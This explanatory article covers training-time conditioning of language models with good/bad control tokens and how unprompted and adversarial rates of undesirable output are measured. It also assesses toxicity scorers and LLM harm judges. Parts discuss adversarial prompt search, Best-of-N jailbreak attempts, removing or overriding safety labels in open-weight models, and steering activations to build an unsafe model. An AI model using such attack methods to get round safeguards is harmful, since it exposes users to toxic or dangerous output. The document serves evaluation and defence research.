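# How training-time conditioning changes the rate of undesirable language model output, with and without adversarial prompts

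## The two rates and what conditioning means

Training-time conditioning trains a language model on labeled text so that a developer can later use the same labels to steer what the model writes. In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) tried it with two labels, good and bad. They ran an automatic scorer over the training text, put a label in front of almost every sentence or line, and trained a small model on the result. They then had the model write with the good label in place. Compared with ordinary training, this cut the rate of undesirable output (toxic language, personal information, badly styled code) by up to an order of magnitude. The rate fell both when the model wrote without a prompt and when an adversary chose prompts to elicit bad text.

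Those are two different rates, and they need not move together. The reason lies in how a language model writes.

### How a language model writes, and what it imitates

A language model takes some text and returns a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. To generate text, a program picks a token at random according to those probabilities, which is called sampling, then adds it to the text and runs the model again. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives an example simplified to four candidate words. After "So long and thanks for", the model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. Because the same model produces different outputs from the same text on different runs, a single output is weak evidence about the model, so researchers sample thousands.

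Most samplers adjust the model's raw probabilities before choosing a token. Temperature is a number that divides the model's internal scores before they become probabilities, and a value below 1 favours the likely tokens. In the textbook example, a temperature of 0.5 raises "all" to 0.59 and lowers "that" to 0.02. Top-p sampling keeps only the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019) introduced it as nucleus sampling. With p at 0.9 and the original four probabilities, the first three words add up to 0.92, so "that" is dropped. Korbak and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 0.7 with p at 0.9. Both settings make unlikely tokens rarer or remove them, so the same model could well have a different measured rate with the settings off.

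The probabilities come from training, which Jurafsky and Martin divide into three stages. Pretraining uses an enormous amount of text, mostly from the web, and adjusts the model's weights to make each actual next token more probable. This produces a base model. Instruction tuning then trains the model on instructions paired with suitable responses. Finally, preference alignment trains it on pairs of responses in which a labeler, usually a person, has marked one as better. Reinforcement learning from human feedback is the best-known version of preference alignment. Fine-tuning means any further training of an existing model, so it covers both of the later stages.

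Language models first learn to produce undesirable text in pretraining. At each position, the loss (the quantity that training pushes down) is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the true next token. This formula is the same whether the token belongs to a recipe or an insult. If one sentence in a thousand of the corpus is an insult, a model that fits the corpus perfectly will produce insults about one time in a thousand, and a model that never produced them would have a worse loss. Korbak (2024), in *Aligning language models with human preferences*, lists other problems that come from training on web text: private details that the model repeats word for word, false claims, and the views of whichever groups write most of the web. To find the source of toxic output, *RealToxicityPrompts* (2020) examined two large web corpora, one of them the pretraining text of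 OpenAI's GPT-2, and found toxic text in both.

A model also imitates the text in its prompt. Korbak and colleagues point out that sloppy code on the web is usually followed by more sloppy code, so a model that sees sloppy code in its prompt will tend to continue in the same way, even when the user wants something better. An adversary can exploit this tendency.

### Two averages over different distributions

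Measuring either rate requires a scorer that assigns each output x a number s(x), with higher numbers for worse outputs. The scorer can be a classifier, a rule-based detector, another model or a person. The developer decides what counts as bad. Korbak states that "human preferences" in his thesis means the preferences of the system's designers.

For the unprompted rate, the researcher gives the model only the token that marks the start of a text, or that token plus a label, lets it write, and averages the scores. For the rate under adversarial prompts, someone first picks prompts in order to make the model misbehave, and the researcher averages over what the model writes in reply. With π for the model's distribution over text and q for the distribution of prompts that the opponent picks, the two are

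$$U=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\pi}\,[s(x)],\qquad A=\mathbb{E}_{a\sim q}\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\pi(\cdot\mid a)}\,[s(x)].$$

The first average, U, weights each opening by how often the model would write it. If a string makes every continuation undesirable, but the model would open with it only once in a billion samples, the string adds about a billionth to U. An attacker who finds the string can use it every time, which raises A to its maximum. A low unprompted rate therefore barely limits the rate under attack. In the 2023 experiments, the conventionally trained model had an average toxicity score of 0.0141 with no prompt and 0.96 on the worst prompts the search found.

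U depends on the model and its sampling settings, while A also depends on the opponent. The same weights give a higher A against a cleverer or more patient opponent. Korbak and colleagues ran ten rounds of automated prompt search, and the average score was still rising at the end for every training method that used the scorer. A robustness figure therefore means little unless it is reported with the amount of effort that went into the attack.

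"Rate" refers loosely to two measures here. Some experiments average a score, as above, while others report the attack success rate, which is the share of attempts that produce an output judged harmful. The two are not interchangeable, because an average toxicity of 0.01 could come from one output that scores 1 and ninety-nine that score 0, or from a hundred outputs that each score 0.01.

### What the label does

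Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable by Design*, explain conditioning with a corpus that mixes two kinds of text, Wikipedia articles and Reddit posts. A model without labels has to work out from the text so far which kind it is continuing, and its prediction blends the two possibilities:

$$P(w\mid c)=g_W\,P(w\mid c,\text{Wikipedia})+g_R\,P(w\mid c,\text{Reddit}).$$

Here w is the next token and c is everything before it. The weights $g_W$ and $g_R$ add up to 1 and give the model's estimate, from c alone, of which kind of text it is continuing. That estimate, in their phrase, "belongs to whoever writes the context", since a few Reddit-like sentences are enough to move it. With clean and toxic text in place of Wikipedia and Reddit, the equation describes fairly well the way many adversarial prompts work. If the developer supplies the kind of text as an input, the model no longer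 has to infer it, so one weight becomes 1 and the other 0 whatever the context.

Models seem to make such guesses without any special training. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025), starting a sample with the address of English Wikipedia lowered the toxicity of an ordinary model's output. The reduction was larger for a model trained on documents with web addresses in front of them, roughly as the equation would predict.

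A control token is a special vocabulary item that carries such a label. The model still learns from text labeled bad, including its facts and grammar, but it learns to produce that kind of text after the bad label. At generation time, the developer supplies the good label. By contrast, *Safety Pretraining* (2025) places a tag only inside harmful passages in the training data, and the sampler steers away from continuations in which the model gives the tag a high probability.

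"Conditioning" also has a broader meaning. Any prompt conditions a model in the sense that the output depends on it, and Korbak treats nearly all alignment work, including reinforcement learning from human feedback, as conditioning a pretrained model on evidence about what people prefer. In the narrower sense, the label must be present during training.

### Filtering, refusals and output classifiers

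The most obvious alternative to conditioning is to remove the bad text, which developers do routinely. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes removing sexual and other unsuitable content from the pretraining corpus, scrubbing personal information and deleting duplicates so that the model memorises less, before a separate round of safety training. Filtering and conditioning can start from the same scores, but filtering discards low-scoring passages while conditioning keeps and labels them. Korbak and colleagues argue for labelling because good text is scarce enough that discarding much of it reduces capability, and because a narrower training set can make a model less robust and more biased. *Self-Improving Training & Thinking* (2026) also favours fine-grained control over the removal of capabilities. The argument is weaker where the aim is for the model not to know something at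 all, because a label leaves the knowledge in place.

Refusal training comes after pretraining and teaches a model to decline harmful requests. A base model writing from an empty prompt has no request to decline, so the unprompted rate is a natural test of conditioning but a poor test of refusals. By the time refusal training begins, the model has also already learned to imitate its pretraining data, and Korbak and colleagues cite evidence that large models are slow to forget what they were trained on. Castillo and colleagues note that later fine-tuning can weaken such safeguards even when the new task is harmless.

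A classifier on the output blocks text that scores badly, so the user sees less undesirable text, but the model still produces it at the same rate. Korbak and colleagues note that even the best safety filters of the time missed a large amount of undesirable text. Conditioning applies much the same sort of classifier to the training data. If that classifier mislabels a sentence, the model trains on one slightly wrong example among millions, whereas an error by an output classifier can let harmful text reach a user.

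These methods can be combined. A developer could filter the worst material, label the rest, train refusals and still check the output. This complicates measurement, because a low rate in a finished product could be due to any of them.

### Who controls the label

The case for conditioning assumes that the developer sets the label and the user writes the prompt. In the 2023 attacks, the good label came before the adversary's prompt, and the sampler gave the bad label zero probability throughout the reply. The adversary could write any text but could not change its label. This is a reasonable model of a company that serves a language model through its own interface.

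That picture fits poorly when anyone can download the model's weights, because users can then put the bad label first, and training has taught the model what sort of text follows it. A developer can delete the bad label from the vocabulary before release, but anyone who holds the weights can retrain them, so deletion probably adds more inconvenience than safety. Add-on designs have the same weakness. *MOSAIC* (2026) trains small sets of control tokens, one set per safety category, for a model whose weights stay fixed, so whoever assembles the input can switch off a safety rule by leaving out a few tokens.

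When users can only send text, developers can use standard engineering methods to stop them from entering the label. *StruQ* (2024), a defence against instructions hidden in data, marks the sections of an input with reserved tokens and removes anything resembling those tokens from the user's part. The same filtering would suit a token that labels text as good or bad, but it suits a web address less well because users have legitimate reasons to type one.

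A user may also be able to override the label without writing one. In training, the good label preceded sentences that the scorer rated well. A good label followed by an adversary's string of insults was rare in the training data, so it is unclear whether the label or the insults would have more influence on the output. The training text also had a new label before nearly every sentence, whereas in the 2023 attacks on toxicity and personal information the developer supplied only one, before the adversary's prompt and some distance from the reply. The model may therefore go back to relying on context to determine what kind of reply to produce. The 2023 paper doesn't directly test either point, but both fit its finding that prompt search kept making progress against the labelled models.

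Castillo and colleagues try to close the gap by changing the architecture. Their labels come from a vocabulary of several hundred content features instead of just good and bad. The labels enter through a separate channel that the text-writing part of the model can read but not alter, and the model gets a new set for every segment. They tested whether an attacker's added text could remove a topic that the developer had steered the model towards, which is a proxy for safety and not a measure of harmful output. Under an automated prompt search, their 3-billion-parameter model kept 92% of its steering score, while two stronger models that took the same steering as a plain instruction in the prompt kept 26% and 19%. An older model of similar size, which they fine-tuned to follow steering instructions, is a fairer comparison. It kept 85%, so much of the advantage against this attack came from training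 on steering rather than from the separate channel. The channel mattered more against an attacker who could optimise input vectors directly instead of choosing words. Their model then kept 81% or more, and the fine-tuned one kept at most 42%. When the attacker could also write into the model's inner layers, most of the steering was lost.

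## Deciding whether an output is undesirable

Both averages depend on the scorer, which approximates what the developer cares about. The approximation is nearly exact for code style and much less accurate for toxicity, so a measured improvement in code style is more trustworthy than an equal one in toxicity.

### Toxicity classifiers

Researchers have usually scored toxicity with Perspective API, a free service that Google's subsidiary Jigsaw launched in 2017. It takes a short text and returns a number between 0 and 1. By Jigsaw's definition, a comment is toxic if it is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and other participants would probably quit the conversation because of it. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reviews 241 papers that use or study the service and criticises nearly every step of its construction. For instance, Jigsaw's instructions let raters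 label a comment toxic for rudeness alone, although its published definition also requires that the comment be likely to drive people away.

*Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (Welbl, Glaese and colleagues, 2021) describes Jigsaw's toxicity score as a calibrated probability, so a text at 0.7 is more likely to be toxic than a text at 0.5, but not necessarily more severely toxic. Hartmann and colleagues dispute the calibration because Jigsaw normalised the scores on a dataset in which half the texts were toxic. If a score of 0.7 means a 70% chance of toxicity in that dataset, then by Bayes' rule it means about a 2% chance in a collection where one text in a hundred is toxic. Unprompted language model output resembles that collection much more than it resembles Jigsaw's dataset.

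Jigsaw also retrained the underlying classifier without publishing version numbers. Hartmann and colleagues cite a study that rescored the RealToxicityPrompts benchmark, a set of openings from web text, with a later version of the service. The number of prompts counted as toxic fell by 49%, and a ranking of 37 language models by toxicity changed. Two toxicity figures from different years may therefore differ only because the scorer changed. Nobody will be able to check this after 31 December 2026, which Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives as the service's last day.

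Detoxify, the most widely used open alternative, avoids the versioning problem because anyone can keep a copy of its weights. But its makers trained it on comments from Jigsaw's public competitions, so its definition of toxicity isn't independent of Jigsaw's. According to its documentation, it scores profanity as toxic whatever the author's tone or intent. Korbak and colleagues used Detoxify's probability of toxicity as their misalignment score. They split the training documents into sentences before scoring them, because Detoxify was trained on short comments, but they scored the model's samples whole.

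### Private data, code style and false statements

To detect personal information, Korbak and colleagues used Scrubadub, an open-source tool that uses text patterns to find details such as email addresses, phone numbers, card numbers and logins, and a pretrained name recogniser to find people, places and organisations. The misalignment score is the number of matches per character.

This method counts a lot of text that few people would call private. A sentence that names a head of government and a capital city can count as two hits, and an invented phone number counts as much as a real one. The score is best read as the density of text that looks personal. To find out whether a model leaks someone's details, an evaluator would also have to check that the details are real and appeared in the training data.

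Code style is simpler to judge. The program pycodestyle mechanically applies rules from Python's official style guide, so the scorer is almost the same as the standard.

False statements are harder to score than any of these, because evaluators can't tell from the words alone whether a claim is true. They usually fix the questions in advance so that they can prepare the answers. TruthfulQA, a benchmark by Lin, Hilton and Evans, asks questions, such as what happens if you crack your knuckles a lot, that many people get wrong because of a common misconception. A model that closely imitates web text will tend to repeat the misconception. People or a fine-tuned model can grade the written answers, and a multiple-choice version compares the probabilities that the tested model gives to true and false answers. Because the questions tend to elicit errors, a TruthfulQA result is closer to a rate under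 adversarial prompts than to an unprompted rate, although every model gets the same questions, with no search for new ones against each model.

SimpleQA, which OpenAI released in 2024, asks short factual questions that each have a single answer and don't target common misconceptions. A model grader marks each reply correct, incorrect or not attempted. The false-answer rate depends on whether unattempted questions are counted. For example, a model that declines 50 of 100 questions and answers 10 incorrectly has a false-answer rate of 10% over all questions, or 20% over those it attempted.

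### Model judges for harmful requests

When a user asks for something harmful, the evaluator needs to know whether the model complied. An early benchmark, AdvBench, searched replies for stock phrases of refusal and counted the attack as a success if it found none. This mostly detects refusals, and a reply can avoid every stock phrase and still give nothing useful. Evaluators now mostly use language models as judges to classify the reply, usually with the request included. *HarmBench* (2024), a benchmark of harmful requests, includes a judge trained on data distilled from GPT-4. On the benchmark's own validation set, this judge agreed with human labels about as well as GPT-4 did.

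Recent checks of automated judges on the outputs of attacked models are much less reassuring. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) collected 6,642 human labels on replies from four open-weight models under several kinds of attack. Raters used a five-point scale from refusal to full compliance, and partial compliance or above counted as harmful. The study then tested four judges, including the one from HarmBench, on a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies, where guessing would be right half the time. The HarmBench judge was right 45% of the time on plain requests to Llama-3.1-8B and 58% of the time on plain requests to a larger Gemma model.

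Changing the threshold doesn't make the judges reliable. For another judge, JailJudge, the researchers computed the probability that it scores a randomly chosen harmful reply above a randomly chosen harmless one. On Llama-3.1-8B, this probability ranged from 0.48 to 0.64 depending on the attack, where 0.5 is chance.

These figures come from an unusually hard set of cases. To save effort, people rated only replies that a different automatic judge, StrongREJECT, had already flagged as harmful. This excluded most plain refusals, which make up most replies and should be easy for any judge to classify, so accuracy over all replies would be much higher. The study is better evidence of how often a StrongREJECT flag is correct. By its counts, people rated only 1,437 of the 6,642 flagged replies harmful, which is 22%. (The paper appears to have swapped the percentages, printing 78% beside the harmful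 count and 22% beside the harmless one.) The human labels also measure willingness to comply more than danger, because raters counted a reply as harmful even if its instructions would have failed.

A judge's false positives distort an attack's measured success rate most when the attacker gets many tries. One attack in the study, Best-of-N, makes up to 10,000 attempts at a request with small random changes, and researchers usually count it as successful if the judge flags any reply. If a judge wrongly flags one harmless reply in a thousand, independently each time, it will almost certainly flag at least one of 10,000 harmless replies. In an example from *A Coin Flip for Safety*, Best-of-N had the highest success rate of the attacks before the researchers corrected for the judge's false positives and the lowest afterwards.

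Adding judges has limited benefit. On several kinds of request, the four judges agreed almost unanimously but contradicted the human raters. Judges also differ in how often they flag harmless answers and how often they miss harmful ones. In *MultiBreak* (2026), a benchmark of attacks spread over several conversational turns, Meta's Llama Guard flagged many harmless answers, while a GPT judge flagged fewer but agreed less with people overall.

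### What false alarms do to a low rate

The two kinds of error matter differently depending on how common the bad output is. Let p be the true share of bad outputs, c the share of bad outputs that the scorer catches, and f the share of good outputs that it wrongly flags. The measured rate is

$$m = c\,p + f\,(1-p).$$

If a model produces a bad output one time in a thousand, and a scorer catches 90% of bad outputs and flags 1% of good ones, then among 100,000 outputs the scorer flags 90 of the 100 bad ones and 999 of the 99,900 good ones. The 1,089 flagged outputs give a measured rate of about 1.09%, nearly eleven times the true rate, and only about 8% of them are bad.

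If a new training method cut the true rate tenfold, to 0.01%, the measured rate would fall only from 1.09% to 1.01%. In a test of 4,000 outputs, that is a drop from about 44 flags to about 40. Chance alone moves such a count by six or seven, so the test could not reliably detect the improvement.

If c and f were known, an evaluator could recover the true rate by rearranging the formula:

$$p = \frac{m-f}{c-f}.$$

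The estimated true rate is sensitive to f, the share of harmless outputs that the scorer wrongly flags. With a measured rate of 1.089%, an f of 0.95% implies a true rate of about 0.16%, an f of 1.05% implies about 0.04%, and an f of 1.1% implies a negative rate. Estimating f to within 0.05 percentage points with 95% confidence would require scoring roughly 150,000 outputs known to be harmless. Even then, the estimate might not hold for another model's outputs, because error rates vary with the model that wrote the text, as they did for the HarmBench judge.

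When bad output is common, as it often is under attack, misses matter more than false alarms. Suppose a judge flags 2% of harmless replies and misses 25% of harmful ones. If the true attack success rate is 50%, the measured rate will be 38.5%. If the true rate is 0.1%, the measured rate will be about 2.1%. The measured rate is too high when the true rate is below about 7%, and too low when it is above that. The same judge can therefore overstate a model's rate of bad output without an adversarial prompt and understate it under attack.

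Korbak and colleagues averaged the raw scores, which avoids the need for a threshold, but nonzero scores on harmless outputs still raise the average. If harmless outputs score 0.01 on average, no model can average much below 0.01, even if all its outputs are harmless.

### Human ratings after detoxification

Welbl and colleagues trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on web text and reduced its toxicity in three ways, separately and in combination. They removed training documents that Perspective scored above a threshold, rejected outputs that a separate classifier scored badly, and used a toxicity classifier to steer the model's internal activations while it generated text. The combinations brought the automatic scores close to zero. People then rated 300 outputs per setting, with at least three raters per output.

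The average human rating broadly followed the average Perspective score across methods, so the methods did reduce toxicity. But among outputs that Perspective scored above 0.75, people found far fewer toxic than the scores suggested, and the gap widened as the detoxification got stronger. After the strongest interventions, most of these outputs were false positives. We would expect something like this from the arithmetic above, because removing toxic outputs makes false positives a larger share of the high-scoring outputs that remain.

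False alarms were more common for some subjects than others. With the strictest training filter, 30.2% of the outputs that scored above 0.5 contained the word "gay". Jigsaw had found the same weakness in early tests on harmless sentences in which a man says he is gay.

A filter that wrongly removes such text also changes what the model can write. Welbl and colleagues trained a model on the 22% of documents that the strictest filter kept, and measured how much worse it predicted text about and by different groups. The ordinary model predicted Wikipedia sentences about male and female actors equally well, but the model trained on filtered text predicted those about women less well than those about men. Among the ethnic groups tested, the ordinary model predicted text about Hispanic Americans best, and filtering worsened predictions of that text the most. Filtering also worsened predictions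 more for tweets in African-American English, which the ordinary model already predicted poorly, than for tweets in what the researchers call White-aligned English.

Dialect also distorted the grading. The researchers used tweets as prompts, drew 25 continuations for each, and counted how often Perspective scored at least one above 0.5. For the filtered model, this happened with 22% of the African-American English prompts and 14% of the others. Human raters gave the two groups average toxicity ratings of 0.02 and 0.04, a difference well within the error margins. They rated only 100 outputs per group, so they could have missed a small difference, but their ratings don't support the gap in Perspective's scores.

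*Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (Xu, Pathak and colleagues, 2021) found the same pattern with other methods. It measured perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting a text. Steering GPT-2 away from toxicity through its internal activations multiplied perplexity by 2.1 on harmless tweets in White-aligned English and by 4.3 on harmless tweets that mentioned a minority identity. Stronger detoxification widened the gap. Before any detoxification, perplexity on African-American English was about three times that on White-aligned English. Another method combines GPT-2's probabilities with those of a smaller steering model, and at its strongest setting the ratio was almost 400. That setting is too extreme to show much about ordinary use, but crowdworkers also found that every detoxified model was more likely to go off topic when the prompt was in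 African-American English.

Xu and colleagues attribute the damage to the labels. Raters who don't know the dialect misjudge it as toxic, and words for minorities appear often in text that really is toxic because much online abuse targets these groups. A classifier learns both associations and passes them on to any model it is used to train or steer. Xu and colleagues did not test training on labelled text, but they expected it to show the same bias, which seems right. Korbak and colleagues base their concern about bias from filtering on both of these 2021 papers, but a control token puts the bad label on the same misjudged text, so a model conditioned on the good label would still avoid it.

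### When the same scorer labels and grades

Korbak and colleagues evaluated their models with the same scorers they had used to label the training text, such as Detoxify for toxicity. This tests whether the models learned from the labels, but not whether the labels were right. Both kinds of labelling error, missing undesirable text and flagging acceptable text, make the result look better than it is.

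Toxic sentences that the scorer misses go into the training data with the good label, so the model learns to write them when given that label, and the scorer misses them again in the test. If 1% of an ordinary model's outputs are toxic, the scorer catches 90% of those, and training removes exactly what the scorer would catch, measured toxicity drops to zero while 0.1% of outputs remain toxic. Harmless sentences that the scorer wrongly flags get the bad label, so the model learns to avoid them when given the good label, and the test counts their disappearance as a reduction in toxicity.

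Hartmann and colleagues describe the same circular use of Perspective across the field, where developers used it to filter training text, label datasets for other classifiers, and grade the resulting models. Welbl and colleagues partly followed this practice. They deliberately filtered training data with Perspective because it matched the metric they would report, but they used a separate classifier to reject outputs so that Perspective would only grade them.

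A second scorer helps to the extent that its mistakes are unrelated to the first one's. If it misses a random tenth of toxic text, it will still catch most of what the first scorer missed. The separate classifier in the 2021 study and the version of Detoxify that Korbak and colleagues used were both trained on Civil Comments, a dataset that Jigsaw released. Two classifiers trained on the same raters' labels will probably make many of the same mistakes. A more useful check on a model trained with Detoxify would be a scorer built from other data and another definition of toxicity. A fall in toxicity on both scorers would be hard to attribute to Detoxify's own errors.

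Human ratings are closer than automatic scores to what the developer wants to measure, but they are expensive and raters disagree. In the 2021 study, agreement between raters was about 0.49 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Random samples are also uninformative when bad output is rare. If 0.1% of outputs are toxic, a random 300 will probably include none. Welbl and colleagues therefore picked extra outputs with high Perspective scores and reweighted the ratings to compensate. This finds false alarms efficiently but finds few misses, because misses have low scores and raters read few low-scoring outputs. To put a limit on the rate of misses, people have to read a random sample of the outputs that the scorer passed. If they read 3,000 and find nothing bad, they can be 95% confident that fewer than about one in a thousand of the passed outputs is bad.

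In the 2023 toxicity experiment, the average Detoxify score fell from 0.0141 with ordinary training to 0.0011 with conditional training. Because the scores can't be negative, false alarms added at most 0.0011 to the second average, so the 1% floor in the worked example doesn't apply here. But the second model had learned to avoid whatever Detoxify flags, rightly or wrongly. Some of the drop could therefore come from the model no longer writing harmless text that Detoxify wrongly flags, and the 0.0011 doesn't limit how much toxic text Detoxify could have missed. The 2021 human ratings suggest that a good part of such a drop is real, but they can't establish that toxicity fell by a factor of thirteen.

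## Measuring the rate without a prompt

A model's unprompted rate is an average over every text the model could write, so nobody can compute it exactly. Researchers estimate it from a few thousand samples, and the estimate depends on how they draw the samples and summarise the scores.

### Drawing the samples

Korbak and colleagues used the same procedure for every model in their 2023 study:

1. Give the model only its start token, the one that separates documents in the training text. A conditionally trained model gets the good token after it.
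2. Sample a text of between 10 and 128 tokens at a temperature of 0.7, with top-p at 0.9.
3. Repeat until there are 4,096 texts.
4. Score each text with the scorer that labelled the training data, and average the scores.

A conditionally trained model has also learned to write control tokens itself, one before nearly every sentence or line. For toxicity and personal information, the researchers prevented this by setting the probability of both control tokens to zero, so each text had only one control token. For code, they blocked only the bad token, let the model write a good token before each new line, and deleted those tokens afterwards.

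The rate for a model trained on text labeled with good and bad tokens depends heavily on the starting tokens. The rate is low when the model is given the good token. Given only the start token, the model would presumably generate the bad token about as often as that token appears in the training text, and its rate would end up close to an ordinary model's.

Sampling at a temperature of 0.7 raises the ratio between any two tokens' probabilities to the power of 1/0.7, so a token that was 100 times less likely than another becomes about 720 times less likely. This usually lowers the measured rate of undesirable output, but can raise it when the most likely continuation is undesirable. Korbak and colleagues used the same temperature for all their models, so the comparisons between models are fair.

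Longer texts are more likely to contain something undesirable. If each sentence has a 0.3% chance of being toxic, independently of the others, a one-sentence sample is toxic 0.3% of the time and a five-sentence sample about 1.5% of the time. The scores for personal information and code style are calculated as matches per character, which removes most of this effect from the average. But a single email address then scores ten times higher in a text of 50 characters than in one of 500.

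### Mean, threshold share and expected maximum

Given K sampled texts with scores s(x), there are three common summaries:

$$\bar{s}=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}s(x_i),\qquad F_\tau=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\mathbf{1}[s(x_i)\ge\tau],\qquad M_k=\mathbb{E}\big[\max(s(x_1),\dots,s(x_k))\big].$$

The first metric is the mean score. The second is the share of texts that score at or above a threshold τ, often 0.5. The third is the expected maximum, which is the highest score to expect among k texts, where k is usually 25.

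The conventionally trained model's mean toxicity of 0.0141 is compatible with very different tails:

| Scores | Mean | Share at 0.5 or above | Expected maximum of 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.41% of texts score 1, the rest 0 | 0.0141 | 1.41% | 0.30 |
| 2.82% of texts score 0.5, the rest 0 | 0.0141 | 2.82% | 0.26 |
| Every text scores 0.0141 | 0.0141 | 0% | 0.014 |

The share of texts at or above τ can't exceed the mean divided by τ, and the second row reaches that limit. But the true share could be anywhere from zero to that limit, so a report of an unprompted rate also needs a measure of the tail.

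The two tail measures can also rank results differently. The second row has twice the first row's share above the threshold but a lower expected maximum. A threshold counts a score of 0.5 the same as a score of 1. The expected maximum distinguishes between them, but it selects the highest scores, including the highest-scoring false alarms.

If each text scores either 1 (bad) or 0 (not bad), the expected maximum score among k texts equals the chance that at least one is bad, which is $1-(1-p)^k$ for a rate of p. With 25 texts, that is about 30% at a rate of 0.0141 and 2.7% at 0.0011, the mean after conditional training. Korbak and colleagues also drew 10,240 texts per model to plot the whole distribution of scores. They report that the order-of-magnitude reductions also held in the tail, so the improvement went beyond slightly lower scores on harmless text.

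### The 2020 experiment

The expected maximum over 25 texts comes from *RealToxicityPrompts*, which also contains an early large test of unprompted toxicity. The test covered GPT-1, GPT-2, GPT-3 and CTRL, a 1.6-billion-parameter model trained with a label for the source of each text. CTRL counted as two models, one using its label for web links and the other its label for Wikipedia.

The researchers sampled 10,000 texts of up to 20 tokens from each model, at a temperature of 1 and a top-p of 0.9, and scored them with Perspective. They estimated the expected maximum score among n texts by bootstrapping, which resamples existing data instead of collecting more. They drew n of the 10,000 scores at random with replacement, recorded the highest, and averaged the result over 1,000 repetitions.

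For GPT-2, the expected maximum toxicity was 0.44 with 25 texts and 0.65 with 100. All five models passed 0.5 within 100 texts, and most passed 0.9 within 1,000. GPT-1 reached high scores with fewer texts than the others, which the researchers attribute to the toxicity of the books in its training data. CTRL with the Wikipedia label had a clearly lower expected maximum than the rest.

These curves rise because drawing more texts from the same distribution makes a higher maximum score more likely, so they are compatible with a low rate per text. GPT-2 produced at least one text scoring 0.5 or above in 33% of batches of 25, which implies a rate of about 1.6% per text if the texts were independent. A larger version of GPT-2 did so in 45% of batches, or about 2.4% of texts under the same assumption. The researchers concluded that model size had only a minor effect, which fits their results with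 prompts better than these results without prompts.

A bootstrap also can't produce a score higher than the highest in its pool, so each curve is probably too low as n approaches 10,000. The absolute figures are now mainly of historical interest, because the models are long out of date and Perspective has changed since.

### How precise the estimates are

For yes-or-no outcomes, the usual standard error of an estimated rate, as Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, set it out, is

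$$\mathrm{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{N}}.$$

With 4,096 texts, this gives a standard error of about 0.0018 for a rate of 0.0141 and about 0.0005 for a rate of 0.0011. The true standard errors are smaller, because toxicity scores can fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and for a given mean, such scores vary most when each is either 0 or 1. Even with these overestimates, the gap between the two means is almost seven standard errors, so chance is very unlikely to explain it.

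The size of the reduction is much less certain than its existence. If each text is counted as either bad or not, 0.0011 corresponds to four or five bad texts out of 4,096, compared with about 58 for ordinary training. A rough 95% interval for the reduction is 5-fold to 33-fold. This interval accounts only for random variation in sampling from the two trained models. Retraining either one from a different random start would give a somewhat different rate.

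Bowyer and colleagues consider the usual interval, two standard errors either side of the estimate, adequate for benchmarks with thousands of questions. When bad texts are rare, though, its accuracy depends more on how many there are than on the total number of texts. For an estimated rate of 0.0011, the usual interval runs from about 0.0001 to 0.0021. The Wilson interval, which they recommend for small datasets, runs from about 0.0005 to 0.0027, so both ends of the usual interval are too low.

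If none of the sampled texts is bad, the standard error formula gives zero, as if the rate were known exactly. The bootstrap fails in the same way, since resampling a set with no bad texts never yields one. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) reports tests in which bootstrap intervals for yes-or-no scores contained the true value 69% of the time with 15 samples and 91% with 100. Wilson intervals contained it close to 95% of the time at every sample size tested.

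If an evaluator samples 4,096 texts and finds no bad ones, the result puts an upper bound on the rate of bad texts, p. The chance of drawing 4,096 good texts in a row is $(1-p)^{4096}$, which falls to 5% when p is about 0.0007. The evaluator can then be 95% confident that the model produces fewer than about 700 bad texts per million, though it may still produce some.

### Rates too low for plain sampling

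To estimate a rate to within about 10%, an evaluator needs to see roughly 100 bad outputs. At a rate of one in a thousand, that takes 100,000 samples, and at one in a million it takes 100 million. Researchers have recently tried to estimate such rates from far fewer samples.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, estimate the chance that a chat model answers a given harmful request. They first make an unsafe version of the model by adding a fixed vector to its internal activations, which makes harmful replies much more common. They sample from the unsafe version and then correct for the change by weighting each reply. With π for the original model, ρ for the unsafe one, c for the request, and h equal to 1 for a harmful reply and 0 otherwise, the estimate from k replies is

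$$\hat p=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{\pi(x_i\mid c)}{\rho(x_i\mid c)}\,h(x_i).$$

Suppose the original model gives a harmful reply one time in 10,000, and the unsafe version one time in ten. Among 500 replies from the unsafe version, about 50 will be harmful. If each of those 50 is a thousand times less likely under the original model, it gets a weight of 0.001, and the estimated rate is 50 × 0.001 / 500 = 0.0001, or one in 10,000. An evaluator who sampled 500 replies from the original model instead would have a 95% chance of seeing no harmful reply.

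In the paper's tests, the method matched estimates from 10,000 ordinary samples while using 10 to 20 times fewer. But 10,000 samples can't precisely check rates much below one in a thousand, so the paper's estimates for some outputs, which fall below one in a billion, should be treated as rough. The method also needs access to the model's weights. The formula doesn't depend on a request, so it should also work for unprompted text, with the start token as c.

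The same paper shows that testing only one reply per request can miss many harmful replies. When Angell and colleagues always took the most likely next token, Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful reply to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests. When they sampled 10,000 replies to each request, it gave at least one harmful reply to 74%. False alarms may explain much of that increase, as they did for Best-of-N. If the judge wrongly flagged one in 10,000 harmless replies, those errors alone would produce at least one flag for 63% of requests. The judge was StrongREJECT, and human raters in *A Coin Flip for Safety* rejected most of its flags.

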